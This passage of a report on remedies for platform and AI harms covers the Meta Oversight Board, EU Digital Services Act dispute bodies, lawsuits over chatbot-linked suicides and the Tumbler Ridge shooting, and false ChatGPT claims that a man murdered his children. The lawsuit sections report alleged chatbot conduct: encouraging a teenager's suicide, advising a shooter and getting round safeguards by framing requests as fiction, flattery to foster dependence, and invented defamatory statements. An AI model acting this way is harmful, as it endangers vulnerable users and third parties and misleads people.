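Most appeals concern the platform's own rules. Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe that the Commission found 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions and did not concern content reported as illegal. Many errors are obvious once a person looks. In *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, an interview by Jahangir (2025), University of Amsterdam researcher Paddy Leerssen mentions a photograph of onions that Meta labelled as sexual content. Internal review suits mistakes like this one but is much less useful to someone who thinks the rule itself is unfair.

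People who report abuse have a harder time than people who want a removed post restored. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, found that platforms gave incomplete feedback and no reference numbers, and in some cases had no internal complaint procedure. Without a reference number, a user may be unable to show a court or dispute settlement body which decision they are contesting. HateAid also found that YouTube removed only about a third of the content reported to it.

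### The Oversight Board hears very few cases

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 as an outside check on its moderation. Its members include academics, journalists and people from civil society. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to take the case, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which cases to hear and examines whether Meta's decision fits the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) explains that Meta must carry out the ruling unless that would break the law.

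The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Some decisions cover several posts, but nearly everyone who appeals still gets no remedy from the Board. It looks for cases that raise the most difficult questions about Meta's rules, so a user with a simple, serious and obviously justified complaint has little chance of being chosen.

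The appeals also come disproportionately from places where other forums exist. In 2024, 33% came from the United States and Canada and 25% from Europe. Only 7% came from Central and South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's population, and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Part of the difference reflects how many people use Meta's platforms in each region, but it is too large to assume that people who lack other forums can readily appeal.

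### Recommendations can reach people who never appealed

The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them. In August 2025, the Board assessed what had happened to its recommendations.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
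| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 |
| Declined | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 |

The rows add up to 315, although the Board gives the total as 317. The Board describes 74% of its recommendations as implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 81%, based on an earlier total of 309, but counts every recommendation that Meta had committed to implement or agreed to assess for feasibility. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta had implemented about 75%. The published evidence supports a count of 60 fully implemented recommendations, or 19%, rising to 34% if partly implemented ones are included.

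Even so, some of the 60 probably helped more people than all the Board's individual rulings. Following one recommendation, Meta began to let users who break a less serious rule for the first time avoid a "strike" against their account by completing a short educational exercise. In the three months from January 2025, nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80% finished it. If Meta's estimates are right, about 2.4 million users avoided a penalty this way.

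Another recommendation concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", which roughly means "martyr". Meta had removed more posts for this word than for any other, because it treated every use about a designated person as praise. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%. The team had no comparison group, and events in the Middle East may explain part of the rise.

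The Board also pressed Meta to respond faster to its "Trusted Partners", organisations in 113 countries that warn the company about emerging harm, often during a crisis. Meta resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, although they were sending it four times as much content.

As guarantees of non-repetition, these changes don't bring back an account that someone lost under an old rule.

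### The Board's money

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Complainants at the Williamson mine had no such protection. In April 2025 the Board publicly criticised Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on immigration and gender identity.

The Oversight Board has been expensive. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta has contributed more than $280 million and the Board has issued more than 200 binding rulings. That is about $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also paid for the Board's recommendations and some of it may be unspent.

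A trust protects only the money already in it. In April 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board. Ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), but it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more funding.

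In May the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* new money to secure its work through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, gave it as $13 million, compared with at least $30 million a year under the previous commitment.

The Board is still active. In June 2026 it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). The Board would also like to work with AI companies, but Tolomia reports that this would require changes to its founding documents and that Meta has not moved the idea forward. An AI company that wanted a similar board would do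 better to set one up jointly with its competitors, so that no single funder could decide the board's future.

### How Article 21 works

Article 21 of the DSA gives people in the EU a right to outside review by a certified dispute settlement body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine bodies, each certified by a national regulator for up to five years. A body must be independent of the platforms, including financially, and its members' pay must not depend on who wins. A user can choose any body that covers the platform, the type of dispute and the language.

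The service is free or costs the user a small fee, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins, so even a dispute over one deleted post can be worth bringing. The user signs no legal waiver and can still go to court. In these respects, Article 21 gives claimants better terms than Barrick gave the women at Porgera.

The weakness is that the rulings do not bind the platform, which only has to "engage, in good faith" with the body. The law doesn't explain in detail what good faith requires, and platforms and dispute bodies have argued about it ever since.

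Appeals Centre Europe started work in November 2024 with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. After checking that a dispute is eligible, staff ask the platform for the post. They then decide whether the platform applied its own policies correctly, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may rule for the user by default. If the post is still online, staff can often review it anyway through the user's link.

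### Appeals Centre Europe: most users win by default

These figures for April 2025 to March 2026 are from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Stage | Disputes | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | More than 24,000 | |
| Eligible | 12,400 | 52% |
| Decided | 10,285 | 83% |
| Won by the user | 9,092 | 88% |
| Put right by the platform | Unknown | |

Users won 88% of cases, but 7,378 of their 9,092 wins were default decisions. In the 2,907 cases where staff saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times (59%) and upheld it 1,193 times.

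The share that staff could review depended heavily on what the user wanted.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Reviewed | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account restored | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Own post restored | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Losing an account usually does the most damage, since it can cut people off from friends, photographs and income. Yet users are least likely to get a review in these cases. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

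Suppose Instagram suspends the account of a baker who takes most of her orders there. She appeals to Instagram, loses, and goes to the Appeals Centre, which asks Meta for the post that led to the suspension. If Meta has sent nothing after thirty days, she wins by default. The Appeals Centre can't decide whether she followed the rules, because it hasn't seen the post, and she may still not know why she was suspended. Under Article 21, Meta doesn't have to restore her account, whereas a claimant who wins by default in an ordinary court can have the judgment enforced.

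The rules also give platforms little reason to cooperate. A platform that doesn't send the post loses by default and pays the fee, but it avoids the risk of a reasoned ruling against it that the user could show to a court or a journalist. This doesn't prove that any company withholds content on purpose, but a system that depends on good faith shouldn't make withholding content easier than cooperating.

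Many people don't get as far as a default ruling. The Appeals Centre doesn't take disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts or copyright, and it rejects complaints that lack the necessary details. The Hungarian body has also turned away people whose accounts were suspended after a hack, saying there was no decision to challenge.

Decisions took 65 days on average, within the 90 days the law allows for an ordinary case. In August 2025 new disputes were taking only 19 days, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). The rapid growth in caseload may explain some of the slowdown. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted nearly 10,000 disputes in the centre's first ten months, and in March 2026 the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025.

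### What happens after a ruling

Platforms don't consistently tell the Appeals Centre whether they have followed its decisions, so the last row of its table is empty. In one successful case, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had taken down an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. TikTok also told the Appeals Centre that it had followed a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech.

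Three civil society groups in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted disputes about hateful posts that platforms had left up. The Appeals Centre reviewed more than 1,000 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but it knows of only "a handful" of cases in which the platform acted. In March 2026 it ruled that TikTok should have removed a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine, but the video was still online in mid-April.

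User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what users actually received by asking platforms, in a standard way, what they did after each case. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in 2025 its complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta's platforms. This means that the platform restored the account or post, or removed the content the user had reported, either before a ruling or because of one.

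User Rights also measures how often the final result matched its own view of the case, including cases where it agreed with the platform. The rate was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Many of the 31% of TikTok complainants who got nothing had therefore lost on the merits. Most of the Meta complainants who got nothing did so because Meta didn't do what User Rights recommended.

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations gain if more people use dispute settlement bodies and more platforms invest in handling the cases, which is a reason for caution about their view that the system shows "significant promise". There is less reason to doubt the compliance figures, since a body trying to advertise itself would be unlikely to publish a success rate of under 7% for Meta. The differences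 between platforms may partly reflect different kinds of dispute, but this is unlikely to explain all of a tenfold gap between Meta and TikTok.

### Settling before a ruling

The most useful step at User Rights comes at the start of a case, before any ruling, when staff send the user's explanation to the platform and invite it to reconsider. If the platform agrees it made a mistake, it reverses the decision and the case ends. In 2025 platforms did this in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. At the Central European Appeals Hub, a smaller body in Slovakia, platforms did so in 16 of 165 cases.

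Early settlement avoids the main weakness of Article 21, because a user who already has her account back doesn't need a binding ruling. It probably works because someone at the platform reads an explanation that the automated system or a hurried internal reviewer had missed. This suggests the internal appeal should have caught many of these mistakes, and that users had to go to an outside body to get a proper review.

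But a settled case leaves no reasoned decision. A platform could settle every strong complaint and go on making the same mistakes with users who don't complain. Dispute settlement bodies could reduce this risk by publishing how often each platform settles and which of its rules those cases involve.

### Why platforms say they cannot send the content

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reported that YouTube sent the Appeals Centre no content during its first reporting period, so the Appeals Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. A YouTube spokesperson gave privacy as the reason, telling Courthouse News that the Appeals Centre lacked the safeguards needed to receive users' data and that YouTube would share nothing without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The spokesperson added that creators could still use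 YouTube's own appeals.

The concern has some basis, since a removed video may show people who never agreed to an outside review. But Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, called the reply "disingenuous" in his interview with Jahangir. He said that Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data agreements in far less time, and that YouTube had gone silent for long periods. Leerssen noted that large platforms have used data protection as a shield before. YouTube then signed an agreement and sent its first content within months of the criticism, which suggests that the obstacle was mostly unwillingness. YouTube still says that comments under videos fall outside the DSA.

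Other platforms often say they can't find the post. The Appeals Centre replies that users have supplied the details the platforms agreed were enough to identify it. Hughes accepts that the problem is partly technical, and Eder and colleagues say that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. The Austrian body reports that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered about 44% of its admissible cases. Many AI companies would face the same problem if they had kept no record of the conversation behind a complaint.

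For suspended accounts, the Appeals Centre asks platforms for the last post that broke the rules. Better software won't help if there is no such post. Most of the eligible suspensions were for breaches of "account policies", and a platform that thinks an account is fake may have based its decision on how the account behaved rather than on any single post. Platforms could then fairly say they have nothing to send, but they could still send a summary of the evidence. Some currently send the text of the user's profile, which doesn't help a reviewer.

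Platforms must tell users about dispute settlement bodies, but the Appeals Centre complains that the bodies are "Europe's best-kept secret". Leerssen thinks a one-click link for continuing an appeal would attract far more users than a notice in small grey text. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it did not reply when the bodies asked again in December. Pinterest, which has fewer users than the others, had produced eight eligible disputes in about seven months. HateAid doubts that the procedure is yet the quick and cheap alternative to court that the law was meant to create.

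Allies of US President Donald Trump make the opposite criticism, that the DSA is a tool of foreign censorship. Hughes and Leerssen answered in October 2025 that dispute settlement bodies often tell platforms to restore speech. That is true of default decisions, most of which concern suspended accounts. But the Appeals Centre also overturned 1,714 platform decisions after review in the year to March 2026, and in about 1,350 of them, or 79%, it said a post should come down. The better answer to the critics is that the Appeals Centre applies the platforms' own policies and cannot force anyone to delete anything.

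### Should the rulings be binding?

*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) argues that non-binding rulings still matter because they push platforms to reconsider and together reveal patterns that regulators can use. The DSA lists compliance with these rulings among the ways a large platform can reduce the risks it creates, and platforms must publish the share they have implemented. Regulators can compare that share with the dispute bodies' own records. This may improve moderation in time, but it does little for a user who wants her account back now.

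Making every ruling binding could restore accounts that platforms were right to suspend. Around 5,000 of the default decisions seem to have concerned suspended accounts. When staff did see the evidence in such cases, they agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. If the reviewed cases were typical, enforcing every default decision would restore more than 3,000 rightly suspended accounts, some of them belonging to scammers, which would expose other users to fraud. The real number could be much lower, because the reviewed sample is small and platforms chose what to send.

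Penalising platforms for failing to send evidence makes more sense. A national regulator or the Commission could treat repeated failures as a breach of the duty of good faith and fine the company enough that withholding a post would cost more than defending the decision. Platforms, regulators and dispute settlement bodies have been discussing common standards during 2026, but the Appeals Centre has so far described these as recommendations.

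The argument for binding rulings is much stronger for cases that have been properly reviewed. The main objection is that users choose the body and platforms pay it, so a body that often sides with users will attract more business. The Appeals Centre's record shows little sign of this bias, since it upheld 41% of the decisions it reviewed, but competition among nine bodies could lead them to favour users. Platforms could reasonably be given a short period to appeal to a court or a single review panel, and be required to comply if they don't appeal. The Oversight Board has shown since 2020 that a large platform can operate under binding rulings on individual posts, although so far the Board has issued only a few dozen a year.

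### No compensation

None of these routes pays compensation. A platform, the Oversight Board or a dispute settlement body can decide that a post or account should be restored, that a post should be removed or, in some cases, that it should carry a warning. If the baker earned €1,000 a month through Instagram and got her account back after 65 days, she would still have lost more than €2,000. Someone who endured racist abuse for the same period would at best get the abuse removed. Anyone who wants money has to sue or find another forum, as the Rohingya refugees who accuse Meta of spreading hatred against them have tried to do.

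Leaving money out is reasonable when a platform has wrongly deleted a holiday photograph, and it lets platforms settle millions of appeals without arguing about the size of a loss. It is harder to defend when someone lost their livelihood because of the platform's mistake and the company then ignored a reviewed ruling. A modest fixed payment for each week of delay after such a ruling would give the user a little compensation and the platform a reason to comply that Article 21 doesn't currently provide.

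## Injuries and deaths linked to chatbots: what claimants have obtained in court

Appeals to platforms pay no compensation, so people who blame a chatbot for a death or a serious injury have mostly gone to court. So far, most outcomes are confidential or undecided. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families for undisclosed sums. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced more than 50 suits by September 2026. In December it was still asking judges to dismiss the largest group of suits, which concerns a school shooting in Canada.

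### What the claimants allege

Most of the suits are about suicide, delusions or violence against other people. Charbel Habib's son Mathias died by suicide at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the chatbot persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. It also represents Mariah Hill, who had hoped to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted a reliable source of information. Both say months of conversation drove them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar claim by a man who already had bipolar disorder.

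In other suits, the person harmed never used the chatbot. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The claimants rely mainly on negligence and product liability. For negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict product liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that a design defect or a missing warning caused the harm. A company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case before trial. If the judge refuses, this means only that the claimant might win if the allegations are true.

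### Character.AI: a settlement after 15 months

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that they had released a product that drew children into intense and sexualised relationships without adequate safeguards or warnings. Character.AI denied liability and argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words.

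In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed the product liability claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also rejected defences under Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. That defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the text. However, Conway's ruling was about free speech, so it did not settle how Section 230 applies.

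In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The agreement came 15 months after Garcia filed her suit and almost two years after her son's death. The terms are confidential, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Two months earlier, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, though regulators and politicians were also pressing the company.

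### Raine v. OpenAI: new parental controls and a contested claim

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to help write a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later also alleged that OpenAI had knowingly weakened its safeguards against self-harm to keep users engaged.

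OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he broke its terms of use by using the service without a parent's consent, asking about self-harm and getting around safety measures.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, which his parents have to prove. The 100 referrals are of limited help to OpenAI because they also suggest that the system detected many times that a child was in danger and continued the conversation. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

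In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The controls are a guarantee of non-repetition, but they came too late for the Raines. OpenAI was still contesting the case at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether the family has received any money since.

### Tumbler Ridge: an apology but no accepted duty

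On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it, and she opened a second account. Seven families sued in California in April 2026. In September, pupils and staff who had survived the attack filed 30 more suits (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). They accuse OpenAI of negligence for failing to alert the police, and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

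There is strong evidence for the ban and the internal discussion, but less for much of what the chatbot reportedly told her. The magazine *Mother Jones*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised her on improving an ammunition device and on getting around the chatbot's safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported "dozens of motions" making this argument in September. By then, mediation had failed. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from the talks and blamed the company for the 30 new suits, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). An OpenAI executive said that week that the company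 would "continue to engage in good faith".

On 7 December OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the claims on their merits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI argued that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

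A serious objection to a broad duty to warn is that if OpenAI had to report everyone who described violence, police would question many novelists and angry teenagers, and people in distress might stop talking about how they felt. The objection is weaker for an account that staff had reviewed, found dangerous enough to ban and considered reporting. It also doesn't apply to the claim that ChatGPT itself helped her. That claim depends on the prompts ChatGPT answered, so counting its refusals can't settle it.

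The families' clearest success so far is a ruling on evidence. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, as The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

Ten months after the shooting, no court had ordered OpenAI to pay the victims anything. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologized to them in the spring, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology probably lost some of its value when OpenAI denied in court that it had any duty to call the police.

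### How many suits there are

Stan counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI in June 2026. The total had passed 50 by 4 September, but most of the increase came from Tumbler Ridge, which accounts for 37 suits. The number of suits is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots injure people. These were the main additions during the year:

| Date in 2026 | Who sued OpenAI | Suits |
|---|---|---|
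| April | Families of Tumbler Ridge victims | 7 |
| June | Florida | 1 |
| Early September | Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting | 30 |
| September | British Columbia | 1 |
| 13 October | A mother and two children, over the collection of children's data | 1 |
| 14 October | Eight US states | 8 |
| 14 October | Individuals alleging injury or death | 4 |

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

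OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson said it wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

A California court has grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, so claimants don't have to argue the same preliminary questions in separate cases. A ruling for one family can help the others, but each family still has to show what happened to its own relative.

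### What a settlement gives and what it leaves out

Garcia's settlement ended her case without a trial or years of appeals. Trials can be hard on families because the company may look for other causes of the harm. In suits by teenagers against social media companies, the parties have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A grieving parent may reasonably prefer a private payment to that kind of questioning.

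A company that settles will normally require the claimant to waive legal claims in return. Unlike most of the women at Porgera, a claimant who has already sued usually has an independent lawyer to negotiate the amount. Garcia probably also had a stronger position in the negotiations because Conway had refused to dismiss her case.

Secrecy puts later claimants at a disadvantage. A family that sues Character.AI now doesn't know what Garcia received, so it can't tell whether an offer is low. It can cite Conway's reasoning, but there is no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective or caused a death. A settlement can also include changes to the product, but if those terms are secret, outsiders can't check whether the company has kept its promise.

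A company could publish the number of claims it has settled, the range of payments and the safety changes it has agreed to, without naming anyone. This would give later claimants much of the information they need without exposing bereaved families to the unwanted attention that publishing every amount would bring.

### Does money paid to states reach injured people?

Meta's settlement with American states shows what the new state suits against OpenAI might achieve. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). It also agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily use, but admitted no wrongdoing. The commonly quoted figure of $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas (AEI, *Meta's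 Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

Only part of that money was certain. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) puts the basic payment at $12 billion or more, with another $5 billion if the states persuade Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. Keller found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. The clause could make children safer on other platforms, but it means that nearly 30% of the money depends on what Meta's competitors do, while the number of children harmed has no effect on the amount.

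The states will receive the money over ten years and spend it on programmes such as children's mental health services (So, 2026, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). Wisconsin, for example, will get at most $313 million (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). Spread evenly, that is about $31 million a year, or roughly $26 for each of the state's 1.2 million children. It could pay for a useful number of counsellors, and a teenager harmed by Instagram might see one. That would be a kind of rehabilitation, but the teenager would receive it as a Wisconsin resident and would have no claim to a share of the money.

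The money may not even stay with children's services. After the 1998 tobacco settlement, many states spent much of what they received on other parts of their budgets. To prevent this, a settlement can require separate accounts and yearly reports on how many young people received care.

The Meta settlement leaves injured people free to sue. It does not directly affect thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). States can also win product changes that would be hard for one family to get, and victims don't have to pay for the states' litigation.

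State settlements with AI companies would do more for injured people if states reserved part of the money for them. Otherwise, a state could win billions of dollars over people's injuries and pay those people nothing. Suppose states settled with a chatbot company for $2 billion and put 10% into a compensation fund. The fund could pay an average of $40,000 to 5,000 people, using a published schedule like the one at Rana Plaza. Deciding who qualifies would be harder than it was there, and the states would have less to spend on prevention.

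### Who cannot use this route

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them, so the estimate doesn't show how many people were harmed. But if ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a thousand of them, 1,200 people would have had a possible complaint in one week, many times the number who have sued.

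Finding a lawyer is probably the first obstacle. Tech Justice Law and partner firms had brought a dozen suits against OpenAI before October, and one Vancouver firm filed dozens for Tumbler Ridge victims. Small groups of lawyers can't take every strong case, and they have good reason to choose cases of death or severe injury with clear records.

People with smaller losses are even less likely to get legal help. The states' complaints mention bad tax advice. If such advice cost someone $3,000, a lawyer working for a third of the award would earn at most $1,000, far less than the cost of preparing expert evidence about a language model. A class action can make small claims affordable by combining them.

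However, a developer's terms of service may rule that out. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers barred class actions and sent most disputes to individual arbitration, a private hearing outside court, unless the user had opted out within 30 days. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the past year. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, but a private ruling seldom helps others with the same complaint.

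Courts don't always enforce such terms, particularly against children, who can often void a contract. People who never used the chatbot, like the pupils at Tumbler Ridge, haven't agreed to the terms, so they may find it easier to sue than users do.

People outside the United States can sometimes sue there. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's case in California. The Tumbler Ridge victims have the support of experienced lawyers and their provincial government, but they still don't know whether the American court will keep their cases.

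## False statements, sexual images and wrong answers: the complaint routes that exist

Many people harmed by AI never used the system that harmed them. A chatbot falsely accuses a stranger of a crime, or someone uses an image generator to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude. These people can sometimes get the statement or image removed, but they seldom get money. One of the few documented payments went to a customer who had used the chatbot himself. A small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares.

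### A father called a murderer

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. ChatGPT answered that he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. An acquaintance could easily have recognised him and believed the story.

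The Austrian organisation noyb, which brings data protection cases, complained to Norway's regulator on Holmen's behalf in March 2025. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. Holmen could also claim compensation under the GDPR, but he would normally have to sue for it.

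noyb's *Complaint* (2025) named OpenAI's American company, but by June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over the case. It was still handling the complaint in October 2026, almost 19 months after noyb filed it, according to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

Holmen got some relief much sooner. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person, and ChatGPT no longer called him a murderer. This stopped the known harm, but he received no apology or money, and he can't be sure that the story won't return.

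### Why a false answer is hard to correct

A language model builds each answer by predicting one word after another, so unlike a newspaper's archive, it may have no stored sentence to correct. OpenAI told a Dutch complainant that it had no index for finding a particular person in its training data, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). It could search for an exact identifier such as an email address, but that would not find every mention of the person.

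The fastest fix is a filter that blocks a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely called a convicted criminal. A filter can work within hours, but it blocks true statements and affects everyone with the same name. It may also miss an answer that identifies the person by job and town. When noyb complained in 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block the data for certain prompts but could not correct it.

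If a chatbot searches the web and repeats a mistake from a page it finds, correcting that page may also correct later answers. This doesn't help if the chatbot misread an accurate page or answered without searching.

Retraining changes the model itself. Engineers can remove material from the training data or add examples of the correct answer, which changes the probability of each word. This is slow and expensive, and it can alter unrelated answers. noyb argues that Holmen cannot be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* points out that a chatbot can invent a false statement that was never in its data, so even full retraining may not be enough.

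Checking whether a correction has worked is also hard. If a chatbot gives the false answer 2% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of never seeing it. They would need about 150 answers in a row without the false claim to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%. A company can run such a test automatically. It could also block the specific false claim instead of the person's name.

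### Defamation suits

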